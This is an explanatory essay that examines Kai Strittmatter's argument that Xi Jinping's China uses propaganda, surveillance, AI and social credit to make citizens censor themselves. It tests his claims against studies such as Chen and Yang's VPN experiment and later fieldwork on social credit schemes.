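# Kai Strittmatter on Xi Jinping's Digital Leninism

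## Who is Kai Strittmatter, and what does he claim about China under Xi Jinping?

Kai Strittmatter is a German journalist who spent about fourteen years in Beijing as a correspondent for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a Munich-based national daily. In 2018 he published a book about China under Xi Jinping, who became leader of the Chinese Communist Party (the Party) in 2012 and president in 2013. Strittmatter argues that Xi is rebuilding a form of dictatorship that had failed elsewhere, and that artificial intelligence (AI) and mass data collection may make it work far better this time. He thinks people who believe the authorities are watching come to police themselves. Others have called the system he describes "digital Leninism".

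Leninism, named after the Russian revolutionary Vladimir Lenin, means rule by one disciplined party that claims authority over the state, the economy, the media and public thought. In China the Party stands above both the government and the army. The country has been Leninist in this sense since 1949, including during the decades of market reform, so the "digital" in "digital Leninism" is supposed to explain what changed under Xi.

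The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann usually gets credit for the label "digital Leninism". The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, used it to advertise Strittmatter's argument in *Life in China's Surveillance State* (2021), a book talk with him. Strittmatter (2020) uses similar wording in *Chinas neue Macht* ("China's New Power"), where he writes of a "digital dictatorship" and, separately, of the norms and values of a "Leninist dictatorship".

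### Career

Strittmatter studied sinology and journalism in Munich, Xi'an and Taipei, according to *Kai Strittmatter*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that specialises in China. He was a student in Xi'an in the mid-1980s and began reporting from Beijing in 1997. Rausgegangen, a German events site, dates his two postings there to 1997–2005 and 2012–2018. CYBERSEC Forum's *Kai Strittmatter* credits him with 16 years in the city, more than those dates allow. Between the postings he worked in Istanbul. He also wrote for the Swiss newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger*, according to Asia Society.

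The gap matters somewhat for the book, whose lost golden age is the heyday of Sina Weibo, a Chinese service much like Twitter that started in 2009. Strittmatter returned to Beijing only in 2012, so he must have known a good part of that period from a distance or through people he interviewed afterwards. He witnessed the crackdown that followed.

After Beijing he moved to Copenhagen as Scandinavia correspondent, and an undated MERICS page still lists him in that post. He has continued to speak about China, and an adult education centre in Munich announced a talk by him in a programme for the Year of the Dragon, probably in the winter of 2024–25. But he made his detailed case in the book and the interviews around it, from roughly 2018 to early 2021. That was before the chatbots and AI agents of the following years, so by AI he means software that recognises faces and voices or sifts personal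 data.

### The book

The Munich publisher Piper released the German original, *Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur* ("The Reinvention of Dictatorship"), in 2018. Old Street published the British edition, *We Have Been Harmonised*, in 2019. The English title comes from a Chinese joke about censorship. After the Party made a "harmonious society" its official goal, internet users began saying that censors had "harmonised" their deleted posts. Strittmatter applies the word to the whole population.

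An American edition, translated by Ruth Martin and with new material on the pandemic, followed in September 2020. Publishers Weekly's review, *We Have Been Harmonized* (2020), mentions three citizen journalists who disappeared during the outbreak in Wuhan. Strittmatter also covers Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police reprimanded for warning colleagues about a new virus. Li's death from the virus set off a wave of anger online.

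He conceived the book on the day in 2016 when Donald Trump won the US presidency. The China Project's *Our future tech dystopia begins in China*, a review by someone who studied with him in Xi'an, gives two reasons. Strittmatter feared that with Trump in office the democracies would lose the credibility, and perhaps the will, to resist Beijing's attempts to change international norms. He had also worked in Turkey as well as China, and the language of Trump and other Western populists reminded him of how authoritarian systems treat words and minds, with "the shameless lie as an instrument of control".

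Turkey probably mattered because it gave Strittmatter a second case of something he could otherwise have attributed to China alone. In *Chinas neue Macht*, he admits that until Trump's election he thought the sense of living in a hall of mirrors, where words are turned upside down, was peculiar to China and other autocracies.

The structure of the German edition, *Die Neuerfindung der Diktatur*, fits this origin. It opens with a chapter on how the autocrat hijacks "our" language, followed by chapters on terror and law, propaganda, the internet and enforced forgetting. The chapter on AI, which presents it as an "update" to the Party's rule, starts only on page 144. Together with the next chapter, on big data and the Social Credit System (a set of programmes that reward and punish conduct), it fills 54 of about 270 pages, or a fifth of the book. Strittmatter's main subject is the Party rather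 than its technology, although The China Project calls the surveillance technology the core of the book.

### Xi's return to ideology and one-man rule

Strittmatter starts with Western governments' failed hope for "change through trade", the idea that if China did enough business with them, its politics would open up along with its economy. He concedes that they had some grounds for it. Deng Xiaoping, who led the country after Mao Zedong, ended the cult of the leader and let cities and provinces experiment. Environmental, religious and civil rights groups formed outside the Party's control. Visiting politicians and economists saw this and assumed that the rest would follow. In *We Can No Longer Afford the Naivety When It Comes to China*, a getAbstract interview from late 2019, Strittmatter says they were naive because the Party "never gave up the core of its political claim to autocracy".

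Xi took over a Party that was, in Strittmatter's words, "stricken by a mood of crisis". Within about six years, he had again named the West as an ideological enemy and brought back open repression, nationalist display, a personality cult and one-man rule.

This is the least disputed part of the thesis, and it has held up well. In von Däniken's 2026 interview *Xi Jinping's Big Bet*, the sinologist Christopher Mittelstaedt says that the Party and its leader have consolidated more power than at any time since Mao. That concerns the top of the system, however. Most of what is original in Strittmatter's thesis concerns a separate question, which is how far such power reaches into the minds of 1.4 billion people.

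### A Party that has stopped fearing technology

Strittmatter sees Xi as only partly a second Mao. Xi "stands in the past with one leg only", he told getAbstract. That leg is in the socialism of the 1950s, which alone would give nobody outside China reason to worry, since the world has watched it fail several times. The other leg is in the information technology of this century. Strittmatter thinks Xi aims to turn a system with a record of failure into one that will outperform its rivals. He reported that Xi was attempting this, and offered a hedged forecast that it might succeed.

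The Party was slow to gain this confidence. Strittmatter says that in the first years of Weibo, citizens pooled their knowledge, held public discussions and for the first time felt part of "a society that deserves the name". After 2012 the authorities brought the network under control with arrests and laws against spreading rumours. The Party then "learned to love the internet", because the phones, cameras and apps that had helped people organise also let officials see what people were doing. Strittmatter calls this combination of old party and new tools a "new operating system" for dictatorship.

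### Control inside people's heads

Strittmatter also distinguishes Xi from Mao in the use of violence. Under Stalin and Mao, terror by armed force was a central and visible part of the regime. In Xi's China, Strittmatter says, visitors hardly see it, but it remains in the background and people know it is there.

Strittmatter's account of how this produces obedience is roughly as follows. Courts publicly sentence a few dissidents to 20 or 30 years in prison without a real trial. The charges are arbitrary, which makes them more effective because anyone could be next. Digital records make the authorities more likely to notice a stray remark, and penalties such as a refused train ticket may come without explanation. Sensible people therefore avoid such remarks, and they have a reason to watch their neighbours too. The Party no longer has to terrorise anybody openly. "In the end, everyone becomes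 his or her policeman," Strittmatter told getAbstract. An earlier version of the idea is Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates behave because they can never tell whether a guard is looking.

Strittmatter thinks the Party intends this. According to The China Project's summary of the book, one aim of the scrutiny is for citizens to internalise the Party's control, so that they censor themselves without a direct order.

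Fear is only part of his explanation, though. In the getAbstract interview he describes Chinese people as "almost carried away" by national pride, and says that many support the Social Credit System because they expect it to punish swindlers. Elsewhere he pictures a country moving towards a blend of George Orwell's *1984* and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which shopping and entertainment lead people to accept surveillance willingly. People who are silent out of fear, conviction or distraction look the same to an observer, but they would behave quite differently if the pressure lifted. A correspondent's interviews can establish that all three groups exist, but not how large each one is. His thesis is most open to challenge here, because it depends on a good deal of the silence coming from internalised control.

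Strittmatter also insists on a large exception to the claim about hidden terror. In Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the Uighurs and other mostly Muslim peoples, the terror is open. He says that more than a million people disappeared into camps there within two years, and that the authorities turned the whole province into a "hi-tech open-air prison". He regards the region as a laboratory for methods that the Party could use elsewhere, so in his view the mild and brutal forms of control belong to the same project.

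### What reaches the rest of the world

Strittmatter's last claim is that other autocrats can buy China's system of digital control. His main example is the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, whose "Smart City" package was by his count in use in more than two hundred cities in 2019. He imagines a mayor in Karachi or Lagos, facing an election and a crime problem, who wants smart sewers and traffic lights and is offered video surveillance with face recognition at a special price. He also told getAbstract that Freedom House, an American think tank, had found Chinese surveillance technology in 36 of 65 countries in 2018, and that half a dozen of them, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, had also imported Chinese legislation. The figure of 36 is best treated as his claim only, because he named the source as *Freedom in the World*, which covers nearly every country rather than 65, and he may have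 confused two reports. More recent statements are no firmer on numbers. The announcement for Hoover Institution's *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025), a panel at Stanford, asserts without measurement that China uses AI and other technologies to "enhance and export its authoritarian governance model". Buying cameras also doesn't make a city's government Leninist, and the mayor in Strittmatter's own example still has to win an election. Countries copying Chinese laws would be much better evidence that China is exporting its system than countries buying its hardware.

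He also worries about democracies, where the Party has no police but can grant or withhold things that people want. Scholars of China need visas, and Strittmatter says quite a few of them already censor themselves. Companies need the Chinese market. When the manager of the Houston Rockets, an American basketball team, tweeted in support of the Hong Kong protests in 2019, Chinese sellers dropped the club's merchandise, sponsors cancelled contracts and its games went off the air. Strittmatter praised the league's head, Adam Silver, for defending the manager's right to speak. In European politics, he writes that China is "practically sitting round the table in Brussels" through Hungary and Greece. This pressure resembles what he describes inside China, but it is much easier to defy because the penalty is a lost contract rather than a prison sentence.

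### His own doubts

Strittmatter allows that the project could fail. A chapter near the end of the German edition is called "The Bet", with the subtitle "When power gets in its own way". The obstacles he sees include an ageing population, inequality and the rigidity of a system with one man at the top. He writes in *Chinas neue Macht* that inequality in nominally communist China is now far greater than in the United States. But when getAbstract suggested that closed systems have no long-term future in a competitive world, he replied, "I wouldn't be so sure about that."

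In the introduction to *Chinas neue Macht*, Strittmatter sets out two pictures of China. Admirers see a magic formula that joins autocracy to an economic miracle, and point to Beijing's giant new airport, built in record time while Berlin's became a fiasco. The other picture is of Wuhan, where a Party obsessed with control and secrecy reflexively covered up the coronavirus outbreak, helping the virus spread in the decisive early phase. Such a system can endanger itself. Yet the Party then contained the virus fairly quickly, detained its critics and declared victory, and many people willingly installed the official health apps. The anger over Li Wenliang's death showed that plenty of independent thought had survived, but the Party soon got past the anger.

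Later observers still cite most of the obstacles he identified. The introduction to von Däniken's 2026 interview names an ageing population, a property crisis and weak growth among the Party's current troubles. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) adds one that bears directly on the idea of citizens who police themselves. Valentin Weber accepts that AI can reduce the Party's dependence on human police officers, but he thinks its weak point will remain the unpredictability of so many people, especially when officials' mistakes cause economic or personal distress.

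## How do language, propaganda and the internet lead people to censor themselves?

Strittmatter starts with vocabulary because people need words to object to anything. The book's first chapter, "The Word", describes an old tactic, which is to "steal your enemies' words and make them your own". For example, Article 35 of China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, of the press and of demonstration. The country has a "parliament", and officials urge citizens to use their "sacred and solemn right" to vote. Lenin had already devised "democratic centralism", in which elected functionaries could dictate policy without opposition, and Mao preached a "democratic dictatorship of the people".

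The Party's talk of "democracy" works even if nobody believes it. Strittmatter says Chinese citizens experience their elections as a farce, which discredits the word. People who know "democracy" mainly as a Party slogan then feel little when a dissident or a foreigner uses it in earnest. He compares the effect to an inoculation that leaves the population "immune. And mute."

The Party calls repression "stability maintenance", or *weiwen*. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, police officers first visit, warn and cajole a person who stands out. If that fails, they threaten and harass the person, then detain them and bring charges, checking with their superiors at each step. Most people never get that far because they know what to avoid saying in public, and they regard those who say it anyway as odd or even stupid.

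"Harmonious society" is another such term. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, introduced the doctrine in 2006, according to China Books Review. Internet users joked that censors had "harmonised" their posts, and they turned the river crab, whose Chinese name sounds almost the same as "harmony", into slang for censorship. These jokes are some evidence against the idea of a mute population, because the people who made them understood the official word and used it to talk about what it was hiding.

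Little of this debased vocabulary is new under Xi. The book's endnotes cite Victor Klemperer's study of Nazi language, Orwell, and an essay by the sinologist Geremie Barmé. Barmé (2012), in *Watching China Watching (III)*, describes a style that some Chinese writers had been calling "New China Newspeak" since the 1980s, and traces it back to before the height of Maoism. So the vocabulary alone can't explain why people became more careful after 2012.

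### Terror as "background radiation"

Terror persists alongside surveillance, but it is mostly hidden. Strittmatter calls it "background radiation". His endnote quotes the political scientist Stein Ringen, who calls the Party's rule a "controlocracy". Ringen thinks that such a system does not need to use terror everywhere, but "the threat of terror is omnipresent", and the state uses enough violence for citizens to know that the threat is serious.

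Besides the arbitrary trials, the Party has used televised confessions to remind people of the threat. Strittmatter discussed them with Anna Zwald in *Every Single One of Them Is at the Mercy of the CCP* (2018). The police arrest an editor or author, threaten or even torture the prisoner, and then make the prisoner read a prepared apology on national television. The confessions reminded many Chinese viewers of the self-criticism sessions of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of 1966–76, though those were not broadcast nationally. Strittmatter cites the proverb "kill the chicken to scare the monkey". A confession can frighten viewers without convincing them, because anyone who assumes that the police forced it learns what the police can do.

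Business leaders apologise too. Joshua Huminski, in a 2021 review of the book for Diplomatic Courier, highlights Zhang Yiming, founder of the news aggregator Jinri Toutiao, who publicly regretted "vulgar content" that had "violated the core socialist values".

In KERA News' *Facial Recognition And Beyond*, a radio interview from January 2021, Strittmatter says that two of his friends arranged over the messaging app WeChat to attend a poetry reading in Beijing in support of Hong Kong's student protesters. Police arrested them on the way. He is sure that the police learned of the plan from the WeChat messages, although an informer could have told them. Either explanation gives the friends' acquaintances a reason to stop making such plans by phone.

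### Forgetting and distraction

In June 1989 the army cleared protesters from the streets around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing hundreds of people and possibly many more. The crackdown is Strittmatter's main example of enforced forgetting, and he devotes a chapter to it, "The Clean Sheet". Huminski writes in Diplomatic Courier that the events "simply don't exist" on the Chinese internet and are fading from common memory. People who have never heard of them can't compare them with what the Party says about itself, so they have no particular reason to doubt the official story.

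The China Project quotes the sociologist Sun Liping, who says in the book that "you can't even ask certain questions". A high school teacher in Beijing told Strittmatter that when his students come across foreign versions of Chinese history, "they look at me helplessly", because they lack the background to connect one fact with another. The newspaper *People's Daily* approvingly calls the desired result a "'firewall' in our brains".

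Ignorance is different from the fear of arrest, though Strittmatter treats both as part of the same internalised control. People censor themselves when they have something to say and decide not to say it, but the teacher's students seem to have nothing to hold back. If they are typical, the Party needs to frighten far fewer people than the word "self-censorship" implies, and it has more to lose if the missing information gets out.

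Nationalism and entertainment fill the gap that forgetting leaves, and officials increasingly combine the two. In *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu (2025) describe political messages that people encounter in films, songs, video clips and games. They say researchers know little about whether this new style draws a larger audience to propaganda or improves people's opinion of the government.

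Strittmatter described one case in which the nationalist message quickly lost its effect. When Donald Trump imposed tariffs in 2018, the trade war fitted Xi's story that America wanted to sabotage China's rise. But Strittmatter told Zwald that people were soon writing that Xi had "wanted too much too early". Academics and economists published essays along these lines, and the censors couldn't contain all of them.

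### Weibo before and after 2013

The microblog Weibo is Strittmatter's best evidence that people once spoke more freely. The China Project quotes a passage in which the writer Murong Xuecun describes those years to Strittmatter as "an awakening: individual, political, aesthetic, cultural".

They were never free of censorship, though. Literary Hub's *Twitter and Facebook All in One* recounts how users kept trying to outwit the censors, who had at first underestimated the internet. In 2009 the government dropped a plan for pre-installed filtering software called Green Dam. Google pulled out of China in 2010, and the blocking of foreign sites grew stricter. Weibo also had its own censors. Liu (2026), in *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor*, follows one of them, Liu Lipeng, who started training in 2011 and got up at five each morning to catch the company bus to an industrial park outside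 Tianjin. Strittmatter mourns a time when the censors had trouble keeping up.

In 2013 police arrested well-known online commentators, and in September the country's highest court and prosecutors issued a rule on online rumours. A false and defamatory post could now bring up to three years in prison if users reposted it 500 times or viewed it 5,000 times. Since authors couldn't control how far a post spread, anyone with a large following had a strong reason to avoid risky subjects. *The great firewall of China*, an essay on Xi's internet policy, attributes a dramatic fall in Weibo posts partly to government measures. Many users were also moving to WeChat in those years, so fear doesn't explain the whole decline.

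By the time Strittmatter wrote that the Party had "learned to love" the internet, conversation had largely moved from an open forum to private chats on one company's servers. He told KERA News that words or whole sentences sometimes vanish from WeChat messages on the way to a friend. Users notice, which regularly reminds them where the limits are.

### What Beijing students did with an open internet

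The Great Firewall blocks foreign websites, but virtual private networks (VPNs) and similar tools can get round it. In the mid-2010s these tools were free or cost up to about $25 a month. Yet the Beijing teacher told Strittmatter that his "incredibly tech-savvy" students used them only "for entertainment, to follow celebrities".

One teacher's impression is weak evidence, but two economists tested almost the same claim on a large scale. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (*American Economic Review*, 2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and observed what they did with it.

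As Chen and Yang's 2018 draft sets out, they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in November 2015. Of these, 331 already used a tool to get round the firewall, so the economists followed them only for comparison. They divided the other 1,476 at random into four groups:

| Group | Free tool for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 185 |
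| Encouragement only | No | Yes | 328 |
| Access only | Yes | No | 313 |
| Access and encouragement | Yes | Yes | 650 |

The encouragement lasted four months. Students received newsletters about blocked foreign websites for the first two months, then quizzes for the next two, with answers on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. They earned $2.50 for each correct round.

Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students in the access-only group activated the tool, whereas 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated it within a week. Fewer than 5% of the active users in the access-only group regularly read foreign news. The newsletters didn't change much either, but the quizzes did. Students with both access and encouragement who had activated the tool went from almost no time on the *New York Times* site to 5.6 minutes a week,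 and they kept reading after the payments stopped. When the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies, broke in April 2016, their reading time rose to more than double its average. About 23% later paid to keep their access.

Reading the foreign press changed students' views. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of Chen and Yang's study, newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They also reported 21.3% less trust in the government. But Chen and Yang found no change in direct political action such as protesting, and the news didn't spread far. When a student read the foreign press and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to be able to answer a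 question about it.

These findings support Strittmatter's claims about forgetting and distraction but weaken his claim about fear. Chen and Yang think that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news to them, and that fear of the government was unlikely to be the main obstacle. A few dollars would hardly have overcome serious fear. The students also knew that the tool logged their browsing anonymously, yet 77% of the men and 62% of the women used it to look at pornography. If they had fully absorbed the idea that they were always being watched, they would presumably have been more careful.

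Chen and Yang measured self-censorship in their survey. They asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government. The other half saw that statement in a list with four harmless ones and reported only how many they agreed with, which hid each person's answer. The share who did not completely trust the government was 68.9% with the direct question and 69.7% with the list, so the students barely censored their answers.

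But that survey was confidential, and Strittmatter's claim is mostly about what people say where others can hear. A student may read the *New York Times* in a dormitory without fear and still never post about it. The sample was also unusual, since 1,490 of the 1,807 students came from one elite university, and about a quarter of all participants had dropped out by the final survey in April 2017. At the other university, Chen and Yang ended recruitment early because of what they call "severe political pressure", which suggests that someone above the students was afraid, even if the students may not have been. It would probably be harder to run such an experiment today.

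### Do people believe the propaganda?

"Propaganda works, censorship works," Strittmatter told KERA News, explaining that people believe much of what they hear because they have no other information. This is in tension with his book, which, as quoted by Diplomatic Courier, describes the Party's intention as "not to deceive, but to intimidate". An absurd message may intimidate better than a credible one, because it shows that the Party can make people repeat it.

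The political scientist Haifeng Huang (2015) developed and tested this second idea in *Propaganda as Signaling*. He argued that only a strong government has the means to impose a single message on everyone, so citizens can infer the government's strength from the effort. Huang surveyed students at a Chinese university who had to take political education courses. In *Study*, an account of the research by his university, UC Merced, he explains that the courses generally failed to persuade students but left them believing in the government's capacity for social control. Students who knew the official messages better were no happier with the government but were less willing to take part in dissent.

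A survey of this kind can't show what caused what, because cautious students may study the official line harder. Huang (2018) addressed this problem with a survey experiment in which he controlled who saw the propaganda. Crude messages worsened people's opinion of the regime but still made them less willing to protest. What people tell a researcher about protesting is weak evidence of what they would do, but persuasion doesn't easily explain the result.

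Strittmatter can be right both that propaganda persuades people and that they see through it, if he is talking about different messages. Citizens can check the claim that China is a democracy against their own lives, and by his account they find it farcical. They can't easily check a report about Hong Kong or the state of the economy, and the students in Chen and Yang's study changed their minds on those subjects once they read other sources. The book would be stronger if it made this distinction, because without it Strittmatter can count both belief and disbelief as proof that propaganda works.

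*Twisted tongue* (2025), a study of Chinese propaganda during crises and policy changes, argues that propaganda that persuades and propaganda that intimidates both have serious limits when the public is increasingly dissatisfied and expects the central government to respond.

### The death of Li Wenliang

In late December 2019 Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor, told former medical school classmates about a virus that resembled SARS. Zhang's *Harmoniously Denied* recounts that police made Li sign a statement that he had spread false rumours and "disturbed the social order". When the magazine Caixin interviewed him on 30 January for its *Q&A* (2020), he was in intensive care with the virus and could reach the outside world only by phone.

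He died a week later. Media outlets retracted their first reports of his death when the hospital said it was still trying to save him, and official confirmation came hours later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A doctor was arrested for warning China about the coronavirus* (2020), internet users called him a hero, a victim and a martyr. They demanded apologies from those who had punished him and wanted the national flag flown at half-mast. DW reported in an interview with Wang Yu that a group of intellectuals had called for a national day of free expression. Wang said the authorities were also deleting posts and suspending accounts.

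This is strong evidence against complete control of people's minds. Many of those who wrote that night must have already held critical views and kept quiet about them, which supports Strittmatter on self-censorship. But the episode counts against his theory of language. "Freedom of speech" is the kind of phrase his theory says the Party has emptied of meaning, yet people used it in its ordinary sense when they needed it.

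Strittmatter disagrees with those abroad who called the outburst the regime's "Chernobyl moment", after the nuclear disaster that discredited the Soviet leadership. In the passages that The China Project cites, he attributes the Party's recovery partly to "censorship, propaganda, repression", and partly to its success in containing the virus and the failures of Western governments. He says the Party "could not have wished for a better partner" than Trump in his handling of the pandemic. The Party also declared Li a martyr, adopting the word mourners had used for him when he died.

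His reply explains why the anger didn't bring down the government, but not what happened to it afterwards. Michigan Public's *Dear Dr. Li* (2021) reported a year later that thousands of people were still visiting Li's Weibo page and writing to him every day. The authorities may have left the page open because they thought a place to grieve was safer than none. In November 2022, crowds in several cities protested much more openly, as Schweizer Monat recounts.

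## What do AI and big data add, and have his forecasts held?

The Party was censoring posts and jailing critics long before it had facial recognition cameras. Strittmatter thinks AI can help it maintain this control with much less effort, because people who believe a machine is always watching will restrain themselves. His forecast that a national system would record every citizen's every action in real time from 2020 is easy to check.

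### The panopticon argument

Bentham, an 18th-century English philosopher, placed the cells of his panopticon in a ring around a central watchtower. Since the inmates can't see whether a guard is inside, the tower can eventually stand empty.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault turned this design into a general theory of power. Strittmatter quotes Foucault's remark that "the perfection of power should tend to render its actual exercise unnecessary". When Zwald asked about it, Strittmatter said that AI makes surveillance "permanent in its effects, even if it is not working all the time".

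Strittmatter cites a 2018 tweet in which *People's Daily* claimed that Skynet, the national camera network, could identify any of China's 1.4 billion people within one second. He doubted this, but told Zwald that "it is enough if people believe it to be true". John Lanchester, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 2019, agreed that such surveillance "doesn't need to work in order to work". The authorities also advertise the surveillance. In an interview with the American radio programme *Fresh Air*, republished by KERA News, Strittmatter described crossings in Shenzhen and Shenyang where a jaywalker's face and name appear on a huge screen while the person is still in the road.

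The argument works only if people know about the surveillance, believe it reaches them, and expect punishment if it catches them and better treatment if they behave. Suppose someone would gain *b* by speaking out and lose *c* if punished. They put the chance of punishment at *p* if they speak and *q* if they keep quiet. Silence is the better choice when (*p* − *q*) × *c* is greater than *b*.

The tweet can raise *p* without any new cameras, which is Strittmatter's point. But anything that raises *q* weakens the effect. Lanchester put the error rate of facial recognition at up to 15%, and a system that often punishes the wrong people gives everyone less reason to behave. The same is true of the arbitrary trials that Strittmatter considers so effective, because they keep people quiet only if quiet people still feel safer than outspoken ones.

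Someone who makes this calculation is just being careful. Strittmatter makes a stronger claim, that control "becomes implanted into your brain". If so, people should stay cautious even when they think nobody is looking. The Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment don't fit this claim well, because they were hardly cautious with a tool they knew was logging them.

Katika Kühnreich raised a different objection in Eurozine in August 2018. Unlike the inmates of Bentham's panopticon, who have no choice, users of a commercial scoring scheme compare their scores, collect small rewards and recruit their friends. Such a scheme relies much less on fear and is closer to the part of Strittmatter's account that draws on Huxley.

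### What the companies told him

Strittmatter visited three of the firms that build the technology. The marketing director of Megvii, a facial recognition company, told him "We want to give the city eyes" and said the data was quite safe because the police kept it. He heard at Megvii's rival SenseTime that cameras could predict when a crowd was about to gather, and could flag anyone moving against the flow as "abnormal". iFlytek specialises in voice recognition and works with the police on software that picks out keywords in speech. Someone at iFlytek described China as "the Wild West right now" because data was so easy to get, according to The China Project.

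He also noticed that iFlytek's Chinese website mentioned a laboratory it ran with the Ministry of Public Security, but its English website did not. This is better evidence than the sales talk, since companies have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

Police results from the same period were more modest. Fortune's *In China Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (2018) reported that more than 40 municipal police forces had bought systems from SenseTime. The company said its technology had helped the Guangzhou police identify over 2,000 suspects and make over 800 arrests since 2017. Skynet's millions of AI-enhanced cameras had helped catch about 2,000 suspects since 2016. These results are useful to the police, but small for a network that can supposedly recognize every face in the country.

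The Party also wants to predict what people will do, which a panopticon can't. Strittmatter cites police plans for systems to "know in advance who might be planning something bad". The Communist Youth League was uploading its members' phone data to a "Smart Red Cloud", meant to predict their future ideas and behaviour. Strittmatter's evidence is mostly about what officials hoped for, rather than whether such predictions are accurate.

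### Xinjiang

The authorities went furthest in combining data with police power in Xinjiang. Strittmatter describes police posts every hundred metres, compulsory phone apps, satellite trackers in cars and petrol stations that scan a driver's face before selling fuel. Officials used free health clinics to collect fingerprints, iris scans and DNA. A central platform combined these data, and he suggests that some people were sent to the camps on the software's output alone, because "police officers don't check each individual case".

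Lanchester estimated in 2019 that 1.5 million of the region's roughly 12 million Uighurs were or had been in a camp. He cites Yalqun Rozi, a textbook editor sent to a camp partly because 60% of the words in his books came from Uighur sources, when the limit for minority languages was 30%.

The technology helped officials in Xinjiang choose and track their victims, but guards and walls held them. Mass internment is overt coercion, so Xinjiang is not an example of a system that has made open terror unnecessary. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because the Party had its densest surveillance there, everybody there knew about it, and the Party still chose to lock people up on a vast scale.

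Strittmatter is partly right to call the region a "laboratory", because companies did develop and test their products there. The word has held up less well as a forecast for the rest of China. Cameras and data platforms are now common in Chinese cities, but many of those cities were buying them anyway, and the Party has not extended mass internment to the whole country.

### Points in Rongcheng

Strittmatter's best-known example of social credit comes from Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province. Every resident started with 1,000 points. Those above 1,050 were AAA citizens, and those below 599 fell into class D, the "dishonest". Residents gained points by donating blood or bone marrow, tutoring a neighbour's children or helping old people to move house. One woman received five points for lending her basement to a choir that sang revolutionary songs. People lost points for jaywalking,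 downloading pirated material, leaving their dog's mess on the grass or pouring out water that froze in front of the house.

Most of this was petty, but some offences were political. Strittmatter told getAbstract that critical comments about the Party and "illegal religious activities" led to the largest point deductions. His hosts also told him that anyone who petitioned a government department would drop to the lowest class.

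Later fieldwork makes that last detail quite believable. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied a "national model" scheme in a city of one million people that they call Meritown, drawing on its 2019 rulebook and over 100 interviews. As SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* explains, the scheme had 389 rules, of which 124 gave rewards and 265 imposed penalties. Seventy-one severe offences lowered a person's class immediately. A quarter of these were political, and 67% of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. Some of the ordinary rules were as follows:

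| Conduct in Meritown | Points |
|---|---|
| 300 hours of volunteer work | +50 |
| Taking part in disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Running a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Teaching at a public school and moonlighting as a private tutor | −20 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |

A resident could therefore make up for abusing a relative with 300 hours of volunteering. Top scorers got discounts on their heating bills, and people in class D faced police monitoring.

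Liu and Rona-Tas also found much less AI than Strittmatter's account suggests. He told getAbstract that Rongcheng evaluated its citizens "around the clock" and that algorithms decided what was good. In Meritown, the data came from bodies such as the traffic police and banks, and staff of village and neighbourhood committees reported everyday behaviour. Government employees faced the closest monitoring under the rules, which even covered playing cards at work. Party control over its own officials is about as Leninist as anything in the scheme, but clerks could do most of it by hand.

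### The 2020 forecast

Strittmatter was less sure about social credit than his forecast implies. In December 2018 he told Zwald that nobody yet knew whether 2020 would bring one system or several regional ones. He thought social credit was probably not decisive, "only one piece in the puzzle". He worried about the intention behind it. The official in charge of Shanghai's system had told him she looked forward to a time when "nobody will even have harmful thoughts anymore".

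Many others made the same mistake about the date. Kühnreich expected every citizen to have a score by 2020. The year came from the title of a government plan, translated in DigiChina's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* explains that 2020 was only the plan's end date, though media coverage had given the impression that a single integrated system would start then. A man named Lin, who had worked on the project, had told The Nation that it did not aim to score individuals nationwide.

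No national score appeared in 2020, and none exists in 2026. In *China's social credit score*, Brussee describes a system that is "lowly digitalized, highly fragmented" and mainly concerned with businesses. Some cities tried scoring people, but Chinese official media criticised several of the pilots, and in 2019 the central authorities ruled that scores could not be grounds for penalties. Rongcheng revised its scheme in 2021, and residents now have to apply to join and can only receive rewards. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes and says that few people use them.

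The most important recent policy document is the CPC Central Committee and State Council's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* ("Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System"), issued in March 2025. It calls social credit a basic institution of the market economy. Local authorities may still evaluate individuals, but they may use the results only as a reference for giving rewards, and they may not include private information or anything unrelated to credit. Penalties that reduce people's rights need a basis in law or regulations. In its English summary, the State Council acknowledges that rules are inconsistent and data is poorly shared, eleven years after the original plan.

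Since then most of the activity has concerned companies. In April 2026 the government published a plan for evaluating firms' credit status, according to LexisCN's *State Council Issues Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System* (2026). As of January 2026, NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed the planned national law as not yet enacted.

Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, regards social credit as mostly a central collection of administrative records, according to Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!*. But in *Untrustworthy*, he points out that China has no independent courts or free media to slow down government experiments with technology.

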